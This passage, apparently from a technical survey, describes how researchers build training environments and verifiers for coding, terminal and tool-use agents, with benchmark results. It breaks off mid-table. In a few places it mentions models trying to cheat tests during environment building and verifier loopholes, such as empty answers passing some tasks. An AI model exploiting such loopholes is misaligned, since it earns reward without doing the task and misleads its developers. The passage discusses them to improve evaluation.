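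The fixed script failed on projects that didn't list their dependencies properly or needed an older version of Python. A model could adapt to each project and, if an installation failed, read the error messages and revise its commands. In 2025 the team also tried an interactive agent, which set up 8 of 18 test projects with one attempt at each. The simpler method set up the same number with three sets of commands and used far less computing power, and the team kept it. In a trial for V2 with a newer model and ten languages, the simpler method succeeded 12.1% of the time on one attempt, less than half as often as the agent.

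SWE-rebench V2 had almost four times as many candidates as the first version, but only about 50% more tasks after the clarity check, from about the same number of repositories. Its main improvement was covering more languages. Other groups have built more environments. The KAT-Coder team raised its installation success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% and built over 100,000 environments in 12 languages. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically to build environments and produced 807,693 of them, checking whether the model had tried to cheat to pass the tests.

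### Planting faults in working code

Mining finds a task first and then tries to make its repository run. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reverses this order. It installs the current version of a repository, confirms that more than 80% of its tests pass, and then adds faults to the code (bug injection). A fault becomes a task if it makes at least one passing test fail, and the gold patch is the change that undoes it.

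All the tasks in a repository start from the same version of the code, so they can share one container. The containers for the whole collection take up 295 gigabytes, while the team estimates that a separate container for each task would take 50 to 150 terabytes. An agent installs each repository, and a person spends about eight minutes per repository checking the agent's commands and setting up the program that reads the test results.

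The team created faults in five ways:

| Method | Share of attempts that broke a test | Tasks | Model cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine several planted faults | 96.9% | 10,092 | None |
| Ask a model to put a fault into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ |
| Change the code by rule, such as deleting a condition | 40.2% | 15,641 | None |
| Have a model rewrite a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ |
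| Have a model undo an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ |

A model then writes an issue from the fault, one of the tests it breaks and the error output. Yang and colleagues report that the collection cost $1,360, but that figure includes issue texts for only about 10,000 of the 50,137 faults. Writing the rest would add about $1,000 at the average of 2.54 cents each.

To compare four of the methods, they trained a small model on the same number of successful trajectories from each. It solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on undone pull requests, 8.8% with rewritten functions and 8.6% with rule-based changes, differences well within the margin of error. It solved only 5.7% after training on faults that a model had deliberately inserted, which make up over a third of the collection. Issue texts written by a model worked about as well as the originals.

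Planted faults may still differ from those that programmers make. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four collections and found that SWE-smith is heavily skewed towards logic errors and has too few of the mismatches between components that are common in large programs. Later projects try to correct this. The agent in *SWE-Hub* (2026) looks for code that other components depend on and plants faults there, so that the symptoms appear some distance from the fault. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses real fixes to turn correct code into faulty code, then trains a model on the results to plant similar faults elsewhere.

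### Scale-SWE: three agents build each task

Zhao and colleagues' own collection, Scale-SWE, also uses real pull requests, but doesn't require them to have tests or a linked issue. Scripts and a language model filtered six million Python pull requests down to one million, and three agents then divided the work.

The first agent installs the software for at most ten pull requests per repository. For each remaining pull request, the pipeline reuses the container from the nearest one in the project's history, and discards the pull request if the tests don't work there. The second agent writes between two and ten tests, runs them on the code before and after the fix, and revises them until they fail on the old version and pass on the new one. It is told not to call newly added functions directly, because the tests would then depend on one programmer's choice of names. The third agent writes the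 problem statement. It sees the tests, so it can mention anything they require, but it must not give away the solution. Finally, a script deletes the later history of the repository, where the agent in training could otherwise look up the fix.

Four doctoral students checked 100 of the tasks and judged 94 valid, though outside checks of the released data were less favourable.

| Collection | Tasks | Repositories | Reported construction cost | SWE-bench Verified score before and after training |
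|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 3,468 | Not reported | Not reported |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 3,617 | Not reported | Not reported |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 128 | $1,360 and about 20 hours of labour | 6.8% → 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE | About 100,000 | 5,200 | Not reported | 22% → 64% |

The last two scores aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different student and teacher models. Both teams trained by SFT on successful attempts, about 5,000 for SWE-smith and 71,000 for Scale-SWE. When Zhao and colleagues trained their student on SWE-smith with their own teacher and procedure, it reached 54.6%. So more than half of the gap between 40.2% and 64% comes from something other than the tasks.

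They attribute the remaining 9.4 points to real data being better than synthetic data. In their third comparison, SWE-Gym, which has 2,400 real tasks from 11 repositories, gave 54.8%. This is almost the same as SWE-smith, with about a twentieth as many tasks, which supports their explanation. But Scale-SWE is also real and did much better than SWE-Gym, so the number and variety of its repositories probably matter as well.

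### Terminal tasks from seeds and skills

Work at a command line, such as configuring a server or cleaning up a data file, rarely leaves a public record with tests attached. Most pipelines for terminal tasks therefore use a language model to generate the tasks. Because the container runs a real operating system with real programs, the model only has to supply the task, any files the task needs and a verifier.

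*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* describes one such pipeline, NVIDIA's Terminal-Task-Gen, which creates tasks in two ways. In the first, a language model turns an existing problem in a subject such as biology or optimisation into a practical task. The agent might have to install packages, read the input from one file and write the answer to another. In the second, the model receives a list of basic skills for one of nine fields, including security, debugging and data processing, and combines three to five of those skills into a new task. In both cases, the model also writes the input files and tests.

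All tasks in a field share one ready-made container, so the pipeline needs only nine containers and never has to repair one for an individual task. It also saves work by omitting reference solutions, which the team considered too difficult to produce without human checking. As a result, some tasks may be impossible.

Other pipelines check the tasks they produce. *Endless Terminals* (2026) keeps only tasks that a strong model solves at least once in 16 attempts, which removes impossible tasks but also any that are too hard for that model. *TerminalWorld* (2026) starts from recordings of real terminal sessions and rebuilds the environment until the recorded commands run again, which has worked for 5,035 tasks. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* began with 639 verified tasks and used accepted new tasks as seeds for later rounds.

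The NVIDIA team had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt its tasks and trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on the trajectories. The team also added about 226,000 trajectories from existing mathematics and coding problems, adapted for the terminal. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 2.5% to 13.0% for the smallest model, from 4.0% to 20.2% for the middle one and from 3.4% to 27.4% for the largest. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 38.2%. The largest model went from 5% to 50% on data processing but solved none of the seven scientific computing tasks, though scientific computing was one of the nine fields in the training data. The category scores are rough because each category has so few test tasks.

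The team always removed tasks that shared a run of 14 words with a Terminal-Bench task, along with some trajectories with obvious flaws. It then tested two stricter filters on the synthetic tasks with the smallest model:

| Trajectories kept | Number | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% |
| Only those the teacher finished | 104,603 | 6.7% |
| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% |

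Both filters made the model much worse. The team suggests that failed attempts are useful because they show the model errors and how to recover from them. The filtered sets were also much smaller, but size doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. Training on only the 139,841 skill-based trajectories, unfiltered, also gave 12.4%, so leaving out the seed-based trajectories, nearly half the data, didn't lower the score. Passing the tests may also be a poor sign of quality when nobody has checked the tests.

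Nebius had the opposite experience with coding tasks, where filtering raised its model's success rate from 48% to 60%. Its attempts came largely from earlier versions of the model it was training, so mistakes could build up from one round to the next, whereas NVIDIA's came from a much stronger teacher. Nebius also used some failed attempts, keeping the part up to where the agent had found the right file or reproduced the fault.

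### What these pipelines leave out

These environments are realistic because the agent works mostly with real software. This also limits them to public software that a pipeline can install and test. SWE-smith chose its repositories from Python's 5,000 most downloaded packages and required at least 1,000 stars. Scale-SWE can write missing tests, but its screening instructions reject projects that train neural networks, need graphics processors or mainly pass requests to an outside service. *OriGent* (2026) extends mining to computer hardware design, with 25,003 candidates from 90 repositories, but excludes changes that require a physical device to check.

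SWE-rebench V2 requires everything to run in one container, which excludes systems that have several services or depend on an external database. Many businesses run on such systems. The shop's refund code could become a task if it were public, but the payment company's service would need a stand-in. TerminalWorld can start several services together when a recording needs them, so developers who limit a pipeline to one container do so for simplicity. Access to private software is harder to arrange, and for settings like the shop's order desk, developers have turned to models that write the whole environment.

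## Tool environments that language models write as programs

Much business software does little more than read and change records, such as when it looks up or cancels a customer's order. A language model can write a fairly short program that imitates this kind of software, with some tables of data and one function for each tool. The finished program runs without the model, so it is consistent and fast. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that the environments took about a seventh of the time in its RL training and the language models took the rest.

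### How EnvScaler writes an environment

Song and colleagues derive EnvScaler's environments from API-Bank and ToolACE, two existing collections of tool-use tasks. A language model keeps only the tasks that depend on stored records, such as "Cancel order #4512", an example from its instructions, and discards the rest, such as general-knowledge questions. For each remaining task, the model infers what kind of system the task belongs to, such as a shop's order system, and writes a short description of that system. The pipeline keeps one description from each group of near-duplicates.

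Next, the model plans the environment by listing the data the system must keep, the rules, and the tools. It divides the tools into those that look up data and those that change it. For the shop, the plan might include data on customers, orders and refunds, a rule that customers can cancel only pending orders, and a tool for cancelling orders.

The model then turns the plan into a Python class, a unit of code that holds data together with the functions that act on it. It writes the data fields first and then each tool separately, with the fields and rules in view. The shop's cancellation tool might look like this:

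```python
def cancel_order(self, order_id):
    order = self.orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None:
        return {"success": False, "error": "Order not found"}
    if order["status"] != "pending":
        return {"success": False, "error": "Order is not pending"}
    order["status"] = "cancelled"
    self.refunds[order_id] = {"amount": order["total"],
                              "method": order["payment_method"]}
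    return {"success": True, "message": "Order cancelled"}
```

An agent that tries to cancel the lamp order gets an error message it can react to, and the program keeps running. A script joins the pieces and throws out any file that isn't valid Python.

Valid code can still behave incorrectly, so two more language-model agents test each environment for 100 rounds. The testing agent sees the current data but not the code. In each round it calls one tool, sometimes correctly and sometimes with a deliberate mistake, such as an order number that doesn't exist. The checking agent reads the tool's code, the reply and the changes in the data, and grades the call as a pass, a warning or a fail. The pipeline discards any environment with an average pass rate below 0.85, which left 191 of 266. The most common faults were type and attribute errors, where code written for one sort of data receives another,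 followed by failures to keep the data consistent.

The surviving environments average 18.58 tools, so each tool gets only about five test calls, and an environment can pass even if about one call in seven goes wrong. In a messaging app that Song and colleagues print as an example, the tool for listing a user's contacts searches for contacts whose own ID matches the user's, which looks like a mistake. The loop also tests single calls rather than whole tasks. A small batch cost an average of $1.02 per environment, three-quarters of it for testing.

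### Starting data, tasks and scores

For each surviving environment, the model writes starting data and then a task based on it. Song and colleagues call the combination of starting data, task and verifier a scenario. They generated about 7,000 scenarios at about $0.06 each, or roughly 37 scenarios per environment.

These worlds are small. The instructions recommend at least three to five entries of each main kind, so Ana's shop might have five orders, while τ-bench's shop has 1,000. An agent could find the right order in a shop that small by reading every one.

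Every task has to change the data, and the instructions ask for one that takes more than a single simple step. To make the verifier, the model breaks the task into a checklist and writes a small function for each item. After an attempt, each function examines the final state and returns true or false. The reward is the share of checks that come out true:

*R* = (1/*K*) · Σₖ **1**[*f*ₖ(*s*_final) = true], summed over *k* = 1, …, *K*

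Here *K* is the number of checks, *f*ₖ is the *k*th checking function, *s*_final is the state at the end of the attempt, and **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Ana's cancellation might have three checks: the kettle order has the status "cancelled", there is a refund for the kettle's price, and the refund goes to her original card. An agent that passes all three scores 1. An agent that sends the refund to the wrong card passes two and scores 0.67. An agent that reads the order and stops scores 0.

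The checklist tests only what its author thought of. Suppose a fault in the program lets the agent cancel the delivered lamp order as well. The agent would still score 1, because no check covers the lamp order. A fourth check could require that order to remain "delivered", but then an agent that did nothing would pass that check and score 0.25.

Despite these weaknesses, the scores separate strong models from weak ones. In a trial on 50 scenarios, where the agent had the full task from the start, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.8 out of 100 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 67.1. The smaller model's best of eight attempts averaged 69.4, so it could often beat its usual score, and RL can reinforce those better attempts.

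### What training in EnvScaler's worlds achieved

Song and colleagues used 140 environments for SFT and the other 51 for RL. The 30-billion-parameter model was the teacher for SFT and supplied about 9,000 trajectories. They measured transfer on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), ACEBench-Agent and τ-bench. The multi-turn part of BFCL has 800 tasks in eight environments, including a file system and a ticketing service. ACEBench-Agent has 50 tasks involving phone apps, food delivery and similar services. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B.

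| Test | Before training | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn | 28.9% | 37.0% | 37.6% | 41.9% |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.0% | 71.7% | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| τ-bench | 38.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 44.8% |

The original table of RL-only results appears to swap the headings for ACEBench-Agent and τ-bench. It lists the untrained model at 38.19% on ACEBench-Agent and 60.00% on τ-bench, the reverse of the main table. The RL-only column above is corrected to match the main table.

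The combined training gained 13.0 points on BFCL and 12.5 on ACEBench-Agent, but only 6.6 on τ-bench. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the 6-point gain was three tasks out of 50, and the smallest trained model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got slightly worse. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller τ-bench gain to the benchmark's complex rules, which require more reasoning. Their own environments have fewer than five rules on average. The RL stage may also have contributed, because it gave the agent the whole task at the start, while τ-bench's customers reveal what they want gradually. Errors in τ-bench's answer keys may also have hidden some of the improvement.

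APIGen-MT covers only the shop and airline environments from τ-bench. In a comparison without step-by-step reasoning, training on it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's τ-bench score from 20.2% to 33.9% but lowered its BFCL score from 6.9% to 3.0%. Training on EnvScaler instead raised the BFCL score to 17.9% and slightly lowered the τ-bench score.

Two further experiments trained Qwen3-4B with SFT alone. In one, Song and colleagues ranked the training environments by how closely their topics and tool descriptions resembled BFCL's. Training on the most similar half gave almost the same BFCL score as training on the least similar half, and both clearly beat no training. The model therefore seems to learn general habits of tool use, though even the least similar environments share the same basic design of records and functions. The other experiment varied the number of environments. Most of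 the improvement came from the first 20, and scores kept rising more slowly after that.

### AgentScaler and AutoForge start from tools

*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) starts with descriptions of more than 30,000 tools, whereas EnvScaler starts with tasks and uses them to find environments. The paper's pipeline, AgentScaler, links two tools if their parameters have similar meanings. For example, it might link "find customer" and "list orders" because both involve a customer ID. A clustering algorithm then divides the resulting network into more than 1,000 domains. For each domain, a language model designs a database and implements every tool as code that reads from or writes to it.

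AgentScaler also generates its tasks in the opposite direction. It walks through the network from one tool to the next, fills in the details, runs each call and records how the database changes. It then writes a customer's request that this sequence would satisfy. Every task therefore comes with a solution that has already run, which EnvScaler's tasks lack. Song and colleagues object that such tasks are often low quality. In the shop, for example, a random walk might change one customer's address, read a review and cancel an unrelated order, a combination few customers would ask for.

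Fang and colleagues used only SFT. They tested their models on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecoms company whose customers can use tools themselves. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the telecoms tasks from 26.3% to 55.3%. But AgentScaler's gains didn't carry over to VitaBench, which covers food delivery, visits to shops and restaurants, and travel. When Cai and colleagues, from the same laboratory at Alibaba, later tested the model on it, the model did worse than the untrained version on all four parts, including 25% against 35% on delivery.

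Cai and colleagues' pipeline, AutoForge, builds environments from tool documentation alone. It made only 10 environments, with 1,078 tasks, but the tasks are designed to be hard. AutoForge merges tool sequences so that one request has several goals, and inserts steps where the agent must reason about earlier results, such as adding up prices. A final rewrite leaves only the information the agent needs to solve the task.

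After SFT and RL, the same 30-billion-parameter model reached 76.3% on τ²-Bench's telecoms tasks. AutoForge's ten environments thus gave a better result than a thousand domains, but AutoForge also had harder tasks and a stage of RL, so the comparison doesn't show that adding environments is useless. Cai and colleagues count τ²-Bench as "in-domain", meaning close to what the model trained on. The model also improved on the Chinese version of ACEBench, which they used as a test further from the training data because its language and tools were different.

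The trained agent's score also depends heavily on the simulated customer. On the telecoms tasks, it rose from 76.3% to 90.4% when GPT-5 played the customer instead of GPT-4.1. A confused customer can make a task impossible, so during training AutoForge uses a language model to find attempts that failed because of the customer and excludes them from the update.

### Agent World Model builds a thousand databases

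Tool collections limit a pipeline to services that somebody has already described. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with only the names of 100 popular websites, from which a language model invents 1,000 scenarios. For each scenario, the model first writes ten tasks, then works out which tables and tools those tasks require and generates them. If a piece of code fails to run, the pipeline returns the error message to the model, up to five times.

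Each environment keeps its state in a SQLite database, which can itself reject some inconsistent changes, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist. The average environment has 18.5 tables, 129 records and 35 tools in nearly 2,000 lines of code, compared with an average of 662 lines for EnvScaler's environments.

More code leaves more room for mistakes. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from each collection. The inspectors found faults in most of them, though they disagreed on the details:

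| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with faults | 74% or 83% | 88% or 83% |
| Faults per environment | 4.13 or 2.70 | 1.82 or 2.21 |
| Tasks that faults block | 14.0% or 11.5% | 57.1% or 46.8% |

(In each cell, the first figure comes from GPT-5.1 and the second from Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

EnvScaler had fewer faults per environment than Agent World Model, but its faults blocked about four times as many tasks. This may be because Agent World Model builds its tools to suit tasks it has already written, while EnvScaler writes tasks for existing tools and never confirms that anyone can complete them. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from a competing team and from language models rather than from people running the tasks, but the difference is large and both inspectors found it.

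To save computing power, Wang and colleagues trained on only 526 of the environments, using RL without SFT. Qwen3-8B rose from 53.8% to 65.9% on the whole of BFCL, which includes simple single requests as well as long ones. However, its score for recognising when no available tool fits the request fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. They blame a part of their reward that always encourages tool calls and penalises refusals.

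ScaleEnv also relies on data that a language model invents. In a later comparison by the separate Agent-World team, an 8-billion-parameter ScaleEnv model scored 38.5% on τ²-Bench, compared with 37.9% for the EnvScaler model and 26.2% for the untrained Qwen3-8B.

### Agent-World and EnvFactory borrow from real services

A language model asked to invent an environment, such as a shop, tends to produce a typical one. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to use more real-world material. Its pipeline is unrelated to Agent World Model, despite the similar name, but shares some developers with EnvScaler. It takes its themes from tool documentation, industry documents and the published specifications of real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. For each theme, an agent searches the web for real data and saves it as files,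 then repeats the search to add more. A coding agent writes the tools and several tests for each, and the pipeline keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its tests. The pipeline produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

This makes the data more realistic, but a language model still writes the code. A copied specification may include a tool that cancels an order but omit what happens if the payment company is slow to respond, so the model has to guess.

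Dong and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model scores 61.8% on τ²-Bench, but that figure matches the average of its shop and telecoms scores alone, leaving out the airline, its weakest domain. Averaging all three domains, as the same table does for the other small models, gives 54.6%, still far above EnvScaler's 37.9%. The difference can't be attributed to the pipelines alone, because Dong and colleagues began with 40,000 trajectories from one of ByteDance's in-house models, while Song and colleagues had 9,000 from a 30-billion-parameter open model.

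MCP-Mark, which tests agents on software such as GitHub, Notion and the database system Postgres, is closer to what Agent-World imitates. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 2.4% to 8.9%, while the EnvScaler model scored 5.6%. Most of the improvement was in file systems and Postgres, and Qwen3-8B scored only 4.4% on GitHub and 3.6% on Notion.

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach on a much smaller scale, producing 85 environments. One agent looks for gaps in the existing collection and finds documentation for real services that could fill them. A second agent writes the database and tools, and a third tests them and sends back error reports until everything passes or the process reaches its revision limit.

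EnvFactory accounts for what a customer would know. Ana can give her name, but she is unlikely to remember the shop's internal order number. When the pipeline picks a tool that needs such a number, it first adds another tool that can find it. It also rewrites stiff requests to sound more natural, so "cancel the kettle order and refund the original card" might become "I don't need the kettle any more". In a trial with 250 trajectories, this rewriting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's BFCL multi-turn score only from 43% to 44%.

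With only 2,575 training trajectories, EnvFactory raised Qwen3-8B's score from 5.2% to 13.8% on MCP-Atlas, another test with real MCP servers. The EnvScaler model scored 9.6% on MCP-Atlas, but it beat the EnvFactory model on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, 51.9% to 49.0%.

### Checking the final state or the sequence of calls

AutoForge runs a reference sequence of calls only to compute the correct final state. An attempt earns 1 if it ends in exactly that state and 0 otherwise. AutoForge doesn't compare the agent's calls with the reference sequence, which would be the simplest way to grade, because an agent can often reach the right result by several routes, as in AppWorld, and such a verifier would accept only one of them.

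An exact comparison would catch the needless cancellation of the lamp order, which EnvScaler's checklist could miss. But it gives no credit for a partly finished task, and it could fail an agent over a harmless difference, such as the wording of a note on the order.

Neither method works for requests that change nothing. If Ana only asks whether the kettle has left the warehouse, the final state can't show whether the agent answered correctly. The same weakness let an empty response pass some of τ-bench's airline tasks. For read-only tasks, Fang and colleagues keep a trajectory only if its calls match the reference exactly. This throws away some good trajectories, which is acceptable in SFT because the remaining ones make good examples. In RL, the same rule would penalise the model for correct work.

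Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches in RL:

*R* = *α* · *R*_calls + (1 − *α*) · *R*_state − *γ* · *P*_length

*R*_calls measures how well the agent's calls match the reference, *R*_state checks whether the final databases are equivalent, and *P*_length penalises needlessly long sequences. The weights *α* and *γ* set the balance between them. The pipeline marks call details that don't affect correctness, such as the maximum number of search results, and ignores them in the comparison. Of the five values of *α* that Xu and colleagues tried, an even mix of the call and state rewards (*α* = 0.5) did best on BFCL, peaking at 41.4%, and using either reward alone did worse. This is some evidence against relying purely on final states, but BFCL's verifier checks the agent's responses as well as the state, so it may favour a model that learned from both.

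*ASTRA* (2026) avoids a fixed sequence differently. It breaks a question into smaller ones, turns them into an executable environment, rewards the agent for completing sub-tasks, and penalises extra steps.

Wang and colleagues add a language model as judge. Their code compares the database before and after an attempt and passes its findings to GPT-5, which also reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task. They trained Qwen3-8B with three versions of the verifier and tested it on BFCL, a corrected version of τ²-Bench, and MCP-Universe, which uses real MCP servers:

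| Verifier in training | BFCL | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.8% | 26.4% | 6.7% |
| Judge reads the trajectory only | 55.5% | 26.4% | 10.6% |
| Code checks only | 60.0% | 29.6% | 5.6% |
| Code checks, then the judge | 65.9% | 33.5% | 11.2% |

Combining code with the judge worked best on all three tests. Without the database evidence, the judge has to largely trust the agent's account of events. Code alone can mark good work as failed when the environment misbehaves, for example by updating only half of a record. A judge is more useful in environments with many faults, so the difference might be smaller on cleaner software.

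### Comparing the pipelines

The table lists one main result for each pipeline, as its developers reported it. "Qwen3-30B" stands for the 30-billion-parameter model in the AgentScaler and AutoForge experiments.

| Pipeline | Starting material | Form of state | Verifier | Scale | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | Existing tool-use tasks | Fields of a Python class | Share of final-state checks passed | 191 environments, about 7,000 scenarios | Qwen3-8B on BFCL multi-turn: 28.9% → 41.9% |
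| AgentScaler | Over 30,000 tool descriptions | One database per domain | Final state, or exact calls for read-only tasks | Over 1,000 domains | Qwen3-30B on τ²-Bench telecoms: 26.3% → 55.3% |
| AutoForge | Tool documents | List of named values | Exact match of final state | 10 environments, 1,078 tasks | Qwen3-30B on τ²-Bench telecoms: 26.3% → 76.3% |
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | SQLite database | Code checks, then a model as judge | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | Qwen3-8B on all of BFCL: 53.8% → 65.9% |
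| Agent-World | Real tool specifications, industry documents, web data | Data files in several formats | A script, or a model with a list of criteria | 1,978 environments | Qwen3-8B on MCP-Mark: 2.4% → 8.9% |
| EnvFactory | Online documentation of real services | Database with a fixed schema | Final state and calls combined | 85 environments, 2,575 trajectories | Qwen3-8B on MCP-Atlas: 5.2% → 13.8% |

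It would be a mistake to rank the pipelines by these results. The tests differ, and so do the teachers, training methods and amounts of data. Even the same model on the same kind of task can get very different scores from different groups. Four groups have tested EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model on BFCL's multi-turn tasks:

| Tested by | Untrained Qwen3-8B | EnvScaler model | Gain in points |
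|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 28.9% | 41.9% | 13.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | 35.4% | 47.1% | 11.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 41.3% | 51.9% | 10.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 43.9% | 45.0% | 1.1 |

Three of the four groups found a gain of more than ten points, which is good evidence that EnvScaler's training helps with tasks of this sort. Wang and colleagues did not, possibly because of their test set-up. They made every agent reach its tools through two general commands, one to list them and one to call them, and EnvScaler's model may not have adapted to this. In their tests the model also lost almost half its score on BFCL's simpler requests, while Xu and colleagues found no loss on single requests.

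Results for Agent World Model vary between research groups. Its developers measured a gain of 7.0 points on τ²-Bench with Qwen3-8B, and Dong and colleagues found a gain of 8.2, but Xu and colleagues found a loss of 3.9. These disagreements are as large as many of the differences between pipelines. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by varying the tools, tasks and databases within a single pipeline, SynthAPI.

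## Environments simulated by a language model

In a model-simulated environment, a language model called the simulator writes the response to each tool call the agent makes. Adding an app therefore takes little more than a list of what it can do.

### How a cancelled order comes back

A programmed shop computes its reply from the stored state and the agent's action. A simulator usually has no stored state. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write its reply as a draw from a probability distribution:

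*ô*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(· | *d*, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *d* is the description of the environment, *h*ₜ is the history of earlier actions and replies, *a*ₜ is the agent's new action, and *ô*ₜ₊₁ is the simulator's prediction of what the real system would return. Some designs also give the simulator the task, a customer profile or a hidden summary of the world's contents.

Suppose the agent cancels Ana's kettle order at step 4 and the simulator replies "order cancelled". Ana then changes her address and asks about several products. At step 24 the agent lists her orders, and the simulator has to write the list from scratch. To show the kettle's status correctly, it must find the cancellation twenty steps earlier in the conversation and apply it. If it misses the cancellation, the kettle is likely to appear as "pending" again, and the agent may cancel it a second time and issue a second refund. In a programmed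 shop, the cancellation tool changes the order's record at step 4 and the listing tool reads the same record at step 24, so the length of the conversation doesn't affect the result.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) call this silent loss of earlier changes "state drift" in *EnvSimBench*. Some designs make it more likely, such as the tool simulator in *PhGPO* (2026), which receives only a shortened history of recent calls that may omit an early cancellation.

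A simulator may also apply the shop's rules inconsistently. In a coded shop, a developer can read the line that refuses to cancel a delivered order, but a simulator may refuse in one attempt and allow it in the next. This distorts GRPO's comparison between attempts, because one can score higher than another just because the simulator was more lenient. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) stores replies so that the same call in the same task always gets the same answer. But this brings back the first problem, because if the agent looked up the kettle order before cancelling it, looking it up again will still return "pending".

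### From ToolAlpaca to Simia

Early simulated data largely avoided state drift because most of the tools only looked things up. ToolAlpaca (2023) used several language-model agents to simulate about 3,000 cases of tool use. ToolACE later generated its own tools and dialogues of increasing complexity. Neither collection prepares a model well for apps that change data. In *Simulate to Generalize*, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained seven small models on each collection and tested them on AppWorld. Training on ToolAlpaca made five of the seven models worse, and training on ToolACE made three worse.

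*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks that do change data. Its system, Simia, has separate methods for SFT and RL. For SFT, it starts from existing trajectories and discards any that are incomplete or illogical. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives one of the remaining trajectories, the tool descriptions and the policy, and writes a new trajectory in one go, including the customer's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. Simple rules repair broken formatting and reject calls to tools that don't exist.

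About 5,000 trajectories from APIGen-MT, the collection based on τ-bench's shop and airline, grew to 90,000 this way. Training Qwen3-8B on the 90,000 raised its average score on the shop and airline tasks of τ²-Bench from 23.8% to 49.3%. Training on the original 5,000 raised it to 35.7%.

During RL, o4-mini generates a response to each of the agent's tool calls in turn, then judges whether the agent succeeded. Its input includes the tool descriptions, the history and one example trajectory. RL added only 1.7 percentage points to the earlier score of 49.3%.

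Simia avoids programming, but its coverage depends on its starting examples. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the Simia data made for OfficeBench, a test of office tasks such as moving information between spreadsheets, calendars and email. After this training, the model's score on AppWorld's smaller test set fell from 20.2% to 2.5%.

### DreamGym: a simulator trained on recordings

Simia uses general-purpose models without further training. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead trained their own simulator for a system called DreamGym. They collected recorded trajectories from public sources, had a language model explain why each action led to the next state, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write both the explanation and the next state. For web tasks, the simulator lists the elements on a page instead of writing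 out the page's full code, so there are fewer details it can get wrong.

At each step, the language model reads the history, the task and a few similar past steps from a growing store of real and simulated experience. It reasons about the agent's action before writing the next state, and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent has completed the task.

DreamGym also invents new tasks as training goes on. It makes variations of tasks on which the agent's scores vary most, measured by

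*V* = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²

where *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i* and *r̄* the average over *n* attempts. If the agent cancels the kettle correctly in four attempts out of eight, *V* is 0.25, the highest possible value. If it always or never succeeds, *V* is zero, and those are also the cases from which GRPO learns nothing.

When Chen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, the success rate on WebShop, a test of searching for and buying products, fell from 63.9% to 59.2% without the store of experience, 57.3% without new tasks and 55.8% without the reasoning. GPT-4o judged the simulated trajectories much less consistent when the simulator couldn't see the history.

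### SimSAT: 65 apps from twelve domain names

Lee and colleagues at Apple built SimSAT, a pipeline that starts from twelve domain names, such as finance and travel, and needs no recordings or example trajectories. A language model invents 65 apps with a total of 1,062 tools, but writes only each tool's description, inputs and reply format. In further calls, a model generates tasks, rejects unsuitable ones and rewords the rest to sound like user requests.

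The model GLM-5.1 then plays both the agent and the simulator. Ordinary code returns an error for calls with missing or malformed inputs. For valid calls, the simulator receives the task, the user's details, the date and the earlier calls to the same app. Code checks the format of the simulator's reply, and GLM-5.1 checks the reply against the history and sends it back if it finds a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each finished trajectory three times and keeps it if at least two verdicts are favourable.

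SFT on the resulting 13,506 trajectories raised Qwen3-8B from 20.2% to 56.6% on AppWorld's smaller test set and from 7.8% to 43.7% on the larger one, although none of AppWorld's apps were in the training data. The newer Qwen3.5-9B rose from 25.2% to 74.5% on the smaller set. With the number of trajectories fixed at 3,524, training on all twelve domains instead of three raised Qwen3.5-9B's combined score on AppWorld and OfficeBench from 62.5% to 67.7%.

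Lee and colleagues also ran the pipeline with a simulator that couldn't see any earlier calls, so a cancelled order could reappear at any time. The models still learned a good deal from it:

| Model and test | Before training | Simulator without history | Simulator with history |
|---|---|---|---|
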